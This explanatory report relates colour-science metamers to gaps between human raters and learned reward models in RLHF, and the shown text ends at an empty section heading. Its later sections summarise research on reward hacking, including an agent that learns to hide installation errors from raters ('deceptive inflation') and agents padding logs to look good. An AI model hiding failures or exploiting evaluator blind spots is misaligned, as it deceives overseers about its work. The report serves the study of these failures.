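# Metamer mismatch between human raters and learned evaluators

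## Metamers, raters and learned evaluators

Two inputs are metamers for an observer if they differ physically but the observer cannot tell them apart. The word comes from colour science, where it describes lights that have different compositions but look the same. The idea extends to any observer that reduces a rich input to a few internal values, including a neural network, because the reduction loses some of the differences between inputs.

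This matters for training AI because people cannot judge every output a model produces. Developers ask raters, the people who supply human feedback, to compare or score a sample of outputs. A learned evaluator, a trained system that scores outputs in a person's place, handles the rest. Raters and evaluators both miss some differences between outputs. If they miss different ones, the evaluator's scores may depend on a difference that no rater saw, or fail to reflect one that every rater would have noticed.

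### Colour metamers

A light's spectrum records how much energy it carries at each wavelength. Sampling it every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780 gives 81 numbers. Daylight colour vision reduces these to three, because it relies on three types of cone cell, called S, M and L after the short, middle and long wavelengths they mainly respond to. Each type adds up the light that reaches it, weighting each wavelength by its sensitivity there. Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024), in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, write this as linear algebra. If the columns of a matrix C hold an observer's three sensitivity curves, and e₁ and e₂ are two spectra, the lights look the same in the same context when Cᵀe₁ = Cᵀe₂. For a given e₁, this is three equations in the 81 unknown values of e₂, so many spectra satisfy them.

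A world with only four wavelengths is small enough to work through by hand. The sensitivities below are invented round numbers.

| | 450 nm | 500 nm | 550 nm | 600 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S cone sensitivity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M cone sensitivity | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| L cone sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Energy in light A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Energy in light B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

For light A, the S response is 2×2 + 1×4 = 8, the M response is 2×4 + 3×2 + 2×3 = 20, and the L response is 1×4 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 22. Light B differs from A at every wavelength but produces the same three responses, so this eye sees the two lights as the same colour.

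Subtracting A from B gives (+1, −2, +2, −1), a change that no cone registers. The S cone gains 2 from the extra energy at 450 nm and loses 2 at 500 nm. The changes sum to −4 + 6 − 2 = 0 for the M cone and −2 + 6 − 4 = 0 for the L cone. Adding any multiple of this change to A doesn't change the colour as long as no energy falls below zero, so every spectrum on the line from (1, 6, 0, 4) to (4, 0, 6, 1) looks identical. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the null space. With three cones, it has one dimension for four wavelengths and 78 for 81 wavelengths.

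Colour scientists split every spectrum into two parts. As Finlayson, Lin and Kucuk explain in *Matrix-R Theory* (2025), the three responses fix one part, the "fundamental metamer", and the sensors respond with zero to the rest, a "metameric black". Lights A and B share the fundamental metamer (2.5, 3, 3, 2.5). A is that spectrum minus half the invisible change, and B is that spectrum plus half of it. Finlayson and colleagues write about cameras, where the black part can be anything in the null space without altering the recorded colour, so it cannot be recovered from the three responses.

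In the standard colour-matching experiment, which *Inferring Human Observer Spectral Sensitivities from Video Game Data* (2020) describes, a participant adjusts a mixture of three primary lights until it looks the same as a test light. The participant doesn't have to name the colour or say whether they like it. Wandell and colleagues think the research programme's strength comes from this simple task, because researchers can measure matches without a theory of how colours appear.

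### When a match for one person fails for another

James Clerk Maxwell noticed in the nineteenth century that putting a coloured filter between the eye and two matching lights could break the match. The eye's lens is also a filter, and it absorbs more light as it ages. Suppose a second person's lens blocks half the light at 450 nm, so that their S sensitivity there is 1, compared with 2 for the first person. Light A now gives an S response of 6 and light B a response of 5, so the lights no longer match for the second person, even though the M and L responses are unchanged.

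The second person also has metamers. A light C with energies (4, 2, 4, 2) produces responses of 6, 20 and 22 in their eye, the same as A. The first person's S responses to A and C are 8 and 10, so each person can distinguish a pair of lights that the other cannot.

Colour scientists call this observer metamerism, which is a slightly misleading name. *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays* (Trumpy, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) points out that "metamerism" alone means a match, while "observer metamerism" means that two observers disagree about a match. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* (Logvinenko, Funt and colleagues, 2015) uses another established term, "metamer mismatching", for two objects that match under one lamp but not under another. The mismatch between a rater and a learned evaluator is observer metamerism, because the pair stays fixed and the observer changes.

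People with normal colour vision differ considerably. Asano, Fairchild and Blondé (2016), in *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model*, put the standard deviation of lens pigment density at about 19% of the average, and that of the macular pigment, a yellow pigment over the central retina, at about 37%. The peak sensitivities of the cones also vary by a nanometre or two from person to person. International standards leave out this variation by using a "standard observer", an average of a few dozen people.

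The effect of individual differences depends on the lights. Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026), in *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics*, simulated 151 individual observers viewing colours mixed from very narrow bands of the spectrum. Every mixture matched its target exactly for the standard observer. When they chose the bands to keep observers in agreement, the average departure from the intended colour was 0.6 to 1.9 units on the usual colour-difference scale, depending on the colour. When they chose the bands for fine control over the mixture, it was 1.9 to 4.9. By comparison, the small colour differences they used to test the instrument ranged from 0.4 to 3.7. A narrow band samples a person's sensitivity at almost one wavelength, while a broad band averages over many, so individual differences cancel less with narrow bands. Two observers can therefore agree well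 on one set of inputs and badly on another.

Colour blindness is a case where the mismatch runs in only one direction. If the first person loses their L cone but keeps the other two, they won't notice light A changing by (0, 0, +2, −3), because their S and M responses stay at 8 and 20. The L response would have dropped from 22 to 16, so anyone with all three cones sees the change. The reverse cannot happen, because any pair of lights that matches on three cones also matches on two of them.

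An observer with an extra receptor can distinguish some lights that match for everyone else. *Form vision from melanopsin in humans* describes an attempt to use this effect within a single eye. Melanopsin is a light-sensitive pigment in the retina, separate from the cones. To find out whether it helps people see patterns, the experimenters built patterns from pairs of lights that were metameric for the cones but different for melanopsin. They could not rely on the match calculated for the standard observer, because one person's cones might detect a difference that average cones would miss. So they generated 170 variants and looked for the pair that matched for each subject. Anyone who claims that people cannot see a difference likewise needs to say which people this applies to and who checked.

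### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI preferences to give each response a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that became standard. A policy, the model whose behaviour the developers want to shape, acts in a video game or a robot simulation. A rater watches two clips of one or two seconds each and says which is better. The developers train the reward model to fit the rater's answers so far and train the policy to get higher scores from it, and the process repeats. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, so the reward model's score was the only evaluation of the rest.

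What connects a choice between two things to a score for each is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength p and takes the chance that a beats b to be p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of 1 point means about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, as Christiano and colleagues note, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any prediction.

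Training then minimizes a penalty for each comparison, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model gives both responses the same score, the penalty is 0.69. A 2-point lead for the response the rater chose lowers it to 0.13, and a 2-point lead for the other raises it to 2.13. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual architecture for language models, in which developers add a small "head" to an existing model. The head turns the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, into one score.

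That head is a weighted sum, so the cone calculation applies to it, with a single cone. If the internal state has 4,000 numbers, it can change in 3,999 independent directions without changing the score. Losses at earlier stages are worse because, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, once a network of successive stages maps two inputs to the same internal values, no later stage can recover the difference. A reward model built this way must therefore give the same score to any two responses that its underlying language model has mapped to the same internal values.

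Exact ties are rare. The score is a real number, so two responses picked at random will almost never have the same one, even if many directions leave it unchanged. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly criticises continuous scores for putting all responses in a strict order, including those that are equally good. Asking whether an evaluator treats two responses as the same is only useful with a tolerance, a gap in score below which they count as a tie.

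Raters may also want to answer that neither response is better. Christiano and colleagues allowed this, recording "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and dropping pairs the rater could not compare. The penalty above cannot represent either answer because it requires one chosen and one rejected response.

Once the reward model exists, it is used to train the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this step as adjusting the policy's parameters to maximise the average of the reward model's score plus a second term, often a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. At this stage, the rater's wishes affect the policy only through the score. The policy can therefore learn to produce any difference that changes the score, whether or not a person can see it, but the reward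 model does not steer it between versions that score the same.

Like a trained reward model, an AI judge scores or compares responses, but it is a general language model that a developer prompts for the task, and it answers in words. Usually nobody has fitted it to raters' comparisons on that task, so which responses it treats as the same depends on its general training and the wording of the prompt. It can also declare a tie if the prompt allows one, as the widely used prompt for the MT-Bench chat benchmark does. Viswanathan and colleagues count both kinds of evaluator as reward models. The distinction is useful when an evaluator goes wrong, because a developer can sometimes repair a trained reward model with better comparisons, but has to reword a judge's prompt or replace the judge.

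### Four combinations

When two outputs differ, a human rater may or may not see the difference, and a learned evaluator may or may not represent it.

| | Evaluator represents them as the same | Evaluator represents them as different |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater sees them as the same** | Shared metamers. Neither can act on the difference. | The evaluator can act on a difference the rater cannot see. Ordinary adversarial examples belong here. **Oversensitivity** is the version in which people judge two responses equally good and the evaluator scores them differently. |
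| **Rater sees them as different** | **Excessive invariance.** The evaluator merges what people tell apart. | Shared distinction. The two may still disagree about which output is better. |

The colour example illustrates both mismatched cells. Suppose the first person is the rater and the person with the yellower lens is the evaluator. Lights A and B look the same to the rater but different to the evaluator, and the reverse is true of A and C. The example has no shared metamers only because it is so small. With 81 wavelengths and three cone types each, at least 75 independent changes to the spectrum would be invisible to both people.

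The term "excessive invariance" comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). An invariance is a change in the input that leaves an observer's representation or judgment unchanged. Every useful classifier needs some invariances, such as still recognising a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. An invariance is excessive when the change matters to people. To show this, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards, from internal values to a picture. They combined the values that decide the class from one image with all the remaining values from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 categories as the first. They called the procedure "metameric sampling". It uses the same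 decomposition as colour science, keeping the part the observer responds to and replacing the black, the part the observer does not respond to.

Under their definitions, the table sorts pairs of inputs, not single inputs. One doctored picture of a dog can therefore fall in either mismatched cell, depending on what it is paired with. If it is paired with the untouched photograph of the dog, people see the two as the same, but the classifier gives them different outputs. If it is paired with a photograph of a cat that gets the same output from the classifier, people see the two as different. Calling an output a metamer therefore requires specifying both the input it is compared with and the observer, whether human or classifier.

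Making the evaluator less sensitive in general may reduce one mismatch while worsening the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that training an image classifier to ignore small perturbations made it worse at noticing small changes that altered what people saw in the picture. They even found such changes within the range where a classifier was provably stable, so it kept its original label when that label was no longer correct.

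### Three meanings of "the same"

So far, this report has used "the same" in several senses without distinguishing them. The research literature uses it in three senses, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

| Sense | What the person is asked | Evidence that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Can you tell these apart? | Colour matching; adversarial examples with imperceptible changes; training experiments with signals hidden from readers |
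| Same kind of thing | What is this? | Tests with model metamers; adversarial examples that exploit excessive invariance |
| Equally good | Which is better, or is it a tie? | Preference data; tests of reward models and AI judges on equally good answers |

Two images are metamers in the strict sense only if the observer cannot tell them apart. Ordinary adversarial examples are small changes to an image that flip a classifier's decision. If people cannot perceive the change, the original and altered images are metamers for people but not for the model. The formal definition of adversarial examples in Jacobsen and colleagues is looser and requires only that a person would still put both images in the same class. A stop sign with a sticker on it meets that definition even though people can see the sticker.

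Feather and colleagues test the second sense. Their model metamers are inputs synthesised to produce the same activations as a reference input at a chosen stage of a network. Participants named what they saw or heard and did not have to find a difference between the two inputs. The researchers chose this task because a person can use anything in the visual system to tell two pictures apart, while most of the networks had learned only to recognise objects. A network could capture everything about human object recognition and still fail the strict test, in which people try to tell the inputs apart, because it ignores the grain of a tabletop. If people cannot recognise a model metamer as the same kind of thing as the original, they can tell the two apart, so the network fails the strict test as well. If they do recognise it, they may or may not be able to tell the two apart.

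The third sense is further away again. Viswanathan and colleagues use the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are equally good answers. Skywork, a popular reward model, scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, which is slightly below its score for Jack Sock, who was not a winner. They measure this with two quantities. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs that an evaluator scores as equal within a set tolerance. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which it scores the better response higher, by more than the tolerance if there is one. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork scored 83.3% on discriminative ability here and 25% on specificity. That is plainly a fault in the evaluator, but raters can see the difference it is responding to by reading the two names.

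A rater who records a tie may see a difference and think it doesn't matter, or may see no difference at all, and the recorded half-vote is the same in both cases. A rater can miss a difference because of the display rather than the limits of the senses. This can happen under partial observability, where raters do not see everything that matters about an output or how the policy produced it. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which raters judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional pictures. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which from that angle looked the same as reaching for the object. The pictures left out depth, much as the cones drop the metameric black. A second camera would have shown the difference, but more pictures from the first camera or more raters would not have.

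## Theory: what human comparisons can and cannot teach an evaluator

Under the standard training method, raters' answers can teach a reward model about a difference between two responses even when the raters cannot see it. Raters who compare such a pair repeatedly will split about evenly, and an even split is evidence that the two responses should get the same score. Feedback fails to constrain the evaluator when nobody compares these pairs, or when developers throw the answers away. A harder problem is that the two responses sometimes should get different scores, because the raters missed something important.

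### What an even split teaches

Suppose raters compare responses a and b and choose each one half the time. If d is the gap in score, r(a) − r(b), the average Bradley–Terry penalty is

−½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d).

When raters are evenly split, the average penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2 points in either direction. The penalty keeps rising as the gap widens, so equal scores fit best. If raters choose a with probability p, the best-fitting gap is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero only when p is 50%.

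Developers can collect this evidence with or without a "tie" button. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each response, which produces exactly this penalty from a single answer. Forced choices produce it on average, as long as raters who see no difference choose at random. A habit of picking the response on the left does no harm if the developer shuffles the positions, because position is then unrelated to which response has the unseen feature.

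Forcing a choice does distort other scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that raters would call close pairs ties if they could and flip a coin when they can't. They prove that a reward model fitted to those answers understates real gaps between responses. If equally good responses would tie half the time, their formula shrinks a true gap of 2 points to 1.6. Discarding the ties instead inflates it to 2.8. A true gap of zero stays at zero in both cases.

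The gap inferred from an even split is also unusually robust to wrong assumptions about rater error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under that assumption, an 88% win rate implies a gap of about 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 under the plain Bradley–Terry model, while a 50% win rate implies a gap of zero under both.

### Why training data often lack even splits

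Paired responses rarely differ only in a feature that raters can't see. Developers usually make a pair by sampling two responses to the same prompt, and these differ in wording, length and content. Any unseen feature varies alongside features that raters do see. If it tends to accompany the better response, a reward model can use it as a cue. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned surface cues from the Skywork preference dataset, where those cues predicted which response raters had chosen. Readers can see many surface cues, but a reward model can learn a hidden one in the same way.

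Developers also tend to remove the closest pairs. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model on all its preference data "after filtering out samples with similar responses", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) that, for Qwen2, Alibaba's developers kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Practice may have changed since, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found only a vague statement about data quality in the documentation for Llama 4.

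Close pairs can make training worse, which is a practical reason to remove them. Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, took the best and worst as a clear pair, and took the two with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure as a tied pair. DPO still had to treat one member of each tied pair as the winner. Adding the tied pairs made the translations worse and kept the policy closer to the model it started from.

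The drop in quality disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry with models that give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper proposed one of these models in 1967, reasoning that a judge's "sense of perception" might not be sharp enough to detect a small difference. In their model, a beats b with probability sigmoid(d − α), where d is the difference in value between a and b, and α is a threshold. This is not a theory of metamers, because the threshold applies to the difference in value whether or not the rater can see that the answers differ.

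The last obstacle is the amount of data. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference dataset. For one prompt about taking up running, raters had chosen "What kind of running are you interested in?" over "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The gap between the two replies' scores averaged 0.003 points across the ten models, effectively a tie. The standard deviation was 0.22, so a typical model slightly favoured one of the two.

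### An unseen feature that rises with quality

A reward model with two features is enough to show how these problems combine. Suppose

reward = w_q × visible quality + w_s × unseen feature.

In every training pair, the better response is 1 unit higher on both features, and raters, who respond only to quality, choose it 88% of the time. An 88% win rate implies a score gap of log(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, w_q + w_s ≈ 2. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions for every training pair unchanged, just as a change in the null space leaves the cone responses unchanged.

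The table shows how often three of the solutions predict that raters will prefer the changed response.

| Weights (w_q, w_s) | Both features rise by 1 | Only the unseen feature rises by 1 | Unseen feature rises by 3, quality falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 88% | over 99% |

Real raters would behave like the first row, but training tends to produce the second. Developers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, as Christiano and colleagues did, which favors (1, 1) because its sum is 2 and the other two rows have a sum of 4. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same weights without a penalty, because every pair pushes both weights up equally. A policy trained on this reward model gains a point for each unit of the unseen feature, even if it makes responses worse, as long as the unseen feature rises enough to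 compensate.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a more general version, in which the reward is a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the preference data. If acceptability and the feature diverge in use, optimising the reward can shift the policy towards unacceptable outputs that have the feature. In a small example from the paper, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive.

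More data of the same kind would not help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the error in a linear reward model's weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, but it measures that error only along the feature differences that occur in the data. Here the true weights are (2, 0), the learned weights are (1, 1), and the only difference in the data is (1, 1). The error, (−1, +1), is perpendicular to that difference, so by this measure it is zero. The paper also constructs cases in which always choosing the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however large n is. Its remedy is pessimism, which means marking down responses that the comparisons cover poorly.

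Adding n pairs that differ by 1 unit in the unseen feature and in nothing else moves the best fit to w_s = 0 and w_q = 2, because raters split evenly on them. By the standard formula, a comparison with win probability p carries p(1 − p) units of information about the gap, which is ¼ for an even split. The n pairs therefore carry n/4 units, so the standard error of w_s is 1/√(n/4) = 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 pairs. A 55 to 45 split would not be unusual by chance, and it would give w_s = 0.2.

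Whether 0.2 is small depends on how far the policy can push the feature. A policy that raises it by 50 units gains 10 points of reward that no rater would endorse. Keeping the unearned reward below a fixed level therefore takes four times as many pairs each time the reachable distance doubles. Fewer pairs are needed when the two responses differ more on the unseen feature. If they are 5 units apart, the standard error falls to 0.4/√n, so 4 pairs give the same precision as 100 did at the smaller difference, provided raters still can't see a difference that large.

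The extra pairs do not have to be identical in every visible respect, but the data do need variation that separates the two features. Suppose a second batch has responses that are 1 unit better in quality but 1 unit lower on the unseen feature, and raters again choose the better one 88% of the time. Then w_q − w_s ≈ 2. Combined with w_q + w_s ≈ 2 from the first batch, this leaves only (w_q, w_s) ≈ (2, 0).

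Getting that variation requires some idea of which feature to vary. The same mathematical problem arises in robotics when a person demonstrates a task without paying attention to one of its features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) explains that every weight on the neglected feature then fits the demonstrations equally well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes detecting such features from statistical patterns and aiming comparisons at them. Both papers start with a list of candidate features, which may omit features that people cannot perceive.

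### When the evaluator cannot represent the difference

The reverse mismatch is excessive invariance. Suppose two responses have identical features inside the reward model, but people prefer one of them 90% of the time. The model gives them equal scores whatever its weights on those features, so it predicts 50%. Its average log loss is 0.693 nats (using natural logarithms), whereas a model that predicted 90% would have a loss of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats. More labels would not reduce the difference, which averages 0.368 nats per comparison.

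Labels reveal this fault most easily when many raters judge the same pair. If 90 of 100 raters prefer the same response, an evaluator that predicts 50% is clearly wrong. Preference datasets usually contain many pairs with few labels each, which makes the fault easy to miss. Across many pairs on which the evaluator makes this error, if the responses are in shuffled order, the first one wins about half the time, as the evaluator predicts. Its probabilities then look well calibrated, and the pairs look like ones on which people have no clear preference.

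Whether the fault can be repaired depends on what training can change. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed and fit only the final layer, so training cannot remove the 0.368 nats. They note that OpenAI also adjusted the features when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT. In that case, the repeated labels can teach the network to distinguish the two responses, if it still has the relevant information somewhere.

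Training cannot make up for information that the evaluator never receives. For example, a reward model that reads only a transcript cannot learn what raters saw in a video. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that a reward model without memory, which scores each observation separately, cannot distinguish situations that differ only in their history. A model that estimates the hidden situation from earlier observations can distinguish some of them.

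### When the unseen difference matters

In the two-feature example, people would not care about the unseen feature even if someone pointed it out, but in other cases they often would. For example, an AI agent can run hundreds of commands and leave raters to judge only a log or a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does under this kind of partial observability in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

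In their set-up, a sequence s is everything that happened during a task. Its return G(s) is how good it was by the rater's own values. The rater sees only an observation O(s) and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind observation o. They value the observation at the expected return under that belief, Σ B(s | o) G(s), and choose between two observations by the Bradley–Terry rule. A developer who fits a standard reward model to unlimited answers of this kind recovers

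G_obs(s) = the return that the rater expects after seeing O(s),

up to a constant. Two sequences that look the same therefore get the same score, even if one is a disaster. This is the lesson of the even split, learned perfectly, in a case where it is the wrong lesson.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The agent can add a few characters to its command to send error messages where nobody will read them. The numbers below are invented. The installation works half the time, and a rater who finds nothing in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried.

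| What happened | True return | What the log shows | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
| Agent did not try | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

An agent that tries and shows its errors has an average true return of 1, and the rater estimates it correctly. An agent that tries and hides its errors has a true return of 0, but the rater estimates 1.5, so training favours hiding. If the rater were suspicious enough to put more than a two-thirds chance on a hidden failure, the open agent would look better and training would favour it instead. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of this example across a range of such beliefs, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

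They also prove a general result. If J is a policy's average true return and J_obs is its average apparent return, then J_obs − J equals the average amount by which raters overestimate what the policy does, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls this difference the evaluation error. If the policy that looks best is not one of the truly best policies, and a truly best policy does not look best, then moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J. The difference therefore grows, which means that overestimation has increased, underestimation has decreased, or both.

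Lang and colleagues call the first outcome "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". Hiding the errors counts as deceptive inflation whether or not the agent intends to mislead anyone. Overjustification means giving up too much to look good. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, and a rater who suspects that the agent skipped it lowers the agent's score. The agent learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

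### Modelling what raters believe

Part of the problem is treating raters as if they had seen everything. A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could look for returns that, combined with those beliefs, explain their answers. In the installation example, the answers establish that an empty log has a value of −3. Since the rater thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, their returns must average −3. The true returns of −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt satisfy this, but so do 0 and −6. With the second pair, hiding errors has an average return of 3 and is the best thing the agent can do.

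Lang and colleagues show that a return function fits the rater's answers if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant plus a member of a set called the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ. Ker B contains every change in returns that averages to zero under each of the rater's beliefs. It corresponds to the null space from colour science, with beliefs in place of cones. Im Γ contains the return functions that a developer can build by adding up a reward for each state along the way. This restriction sometimes removes all the ambiguity, as in the example with the long logs. Some ambiguity remains in their version of the CUDA example, where a return function with an arbitrarily high reward for a successful installation with error messages switched off still fits the answers.

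They tested the idea on simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. Standard training missed the best policy in all four cases. Training that accounted for the beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because the theory left some ambiguity in that case. They also prove that without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs produce only small errors in the inferred returns.

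People do not hold probabilities for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a few features that the rater cares about. In one of their examples, the features of a block of code are vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity, in that order. One block has true features (1, 0, 0, 1), but the rater misses the vulnerability and believes (0, 0, 0, 1). If the rater notices no vulnerability in any other block either, their scores are compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one.

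Adding one block in which the rater notices a vulnerability solves the problem, because that block's score shows how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities. The rater still misses the vulnerability in the first block, but a learner that accounts for this attributes the first block's score to the features the rater believed it had. A learner that used the true features instead would have two blocks with the same features but different scores. It would average the two and learn half the proper penalty.

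In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible output are weighted sums of the features that raters believe they see in the outputs shown to them. Lang and Forré point out that raters therefore have to notice a bad feature sometimes, but not every time. A narrow form of the original claim about feedback still holds. If no rater ever detects a feature in any output, even a developer with a perfect model of their beliefs can't tell how much they would mind it, unless the developer has other knowledge that ties its value to features they do see.

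Their practical proposal is untested. A developer would make a second version of a capable language model that shares the rater's blind spots, for example by prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or by using a version from earlier in its training. The developer would fit a linear reward to the limited version's internal state, then apply the same weights to the full version's internal state. The authors call the imitation of human blind spots the most speculative part. The limited version may predict what people would say while still representing the truth internally, in which case the method would attribute to raters knowledge they don't have.

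### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some gaps in what comparisons determine are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in the intended use.

Adding a constant to every score passes this test. A less obvious change, called potential shaping, also passes. It assigns a number to each state, then adds to each step's score the number of the state the step enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Suppose the start has the number 1, two intermediate states have 5 and 2, and the end has 0. The route through the first intermediate state gains 4 and then loses 5, while the route through the second gains 1 and then loses 2. Both totals fall by 1, so the ranking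 of the two routes doesn't change.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward, except for potential shaping that shifts all trajectories' totals equally and the values of steps that can never occur. The noise helps because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one trajectory is than another, while raters who never made mistakes would show only which is better.

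By the same test, the ambiguity between the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) is harmless as long as the policy can only produce outputs in which quality and the unseen feature rise together. It becomes harmful when the policy learns to change one without the other. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about using a reward in a new environment, where previously impossible steps may become possible and the old data do not constrain the reward for those steps. For rewards inferred from demonstrations, they prove the stronger result that the learned reward may favour almost anything wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one.

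### Which unseen differences should an evaluator ignore?

Two versions of a program might differ only in a statistical pattern in the variable names, and two others only in a subtle security flaw. If raters notice neither difference and split evenly on both pairs, training pushes the score gap within each pair towards zero, which is right for the variable names but wrong for the flaw. Adding more raters with the same blind spot makes the evaluator more confident of the same answer.

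Developers can make the evaluator ignore everything that raters miss, which removes accidental cues that a policy could exploit but also removes any penalty for hidden flaws. If they don't, the evaluator's response to hidden features depends on correlations in the training data, and it may reward a flaw that tends to come with impressive-looking code.

Methods that separate relevant from spurious features also face this dilemma. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that training can recover the relevant features under certain conditions, including that the spurious features vary across environments while the link between the relevant features and the reward stays fixed. Under its definition, a feature is spurious if the reward does not depend on it once the relevant features are known. If the reward comes from raters who miss security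 flaws, those flaws count as spurious. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves a similar result for cases where the developer has a measured stand-in for the spurious feature, but whoever chooses the stand-in has already decided what is irrelevant.

The missing information has to come from someone or something that can detect the difference, and raters vary in whether they can. Suppose one rater in ten spots the flaw and always rejects the flawed version, while the other nine choose at random. The flawed version then wins 45% of the time, which implies a gap of −0.2. A developer would need about 400 comparisons, which give a standard error of 0.1, to distinguish this result from an even split. Averaging also makes the penalty far smaller than the informed rater would want. Sending the pair to people who can see the flaw would be much more efficient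 than collecting more answers from everyone.

All these results describe simplified raters. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values who follows the Bradley–Terry rule, an assumption they regard as optimistic. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The theory also cannot give the size of w_s in an actual reward model, which developers have to measure by checking whether the model's scores differ on answers that people judge equally good. It cannot show which differences people miss, or how far a policy can move a hidden feature before its outputs look wrong to a rater.

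## Experiments that show people what a neural network treats as identical

Researchers who can read a network's internal values can run experiments to find some of the differences it ignores, which theory alone does not reveal. They build an input that the network represents almost exactly as it represents a photograph or a recording, then ask people what they see or hear. If people can't recognise it, the network is treating inputs that people can tell apart as nearly identical. Vision scientists had already used such tests on models of human sight.

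### Models of peripheral vision

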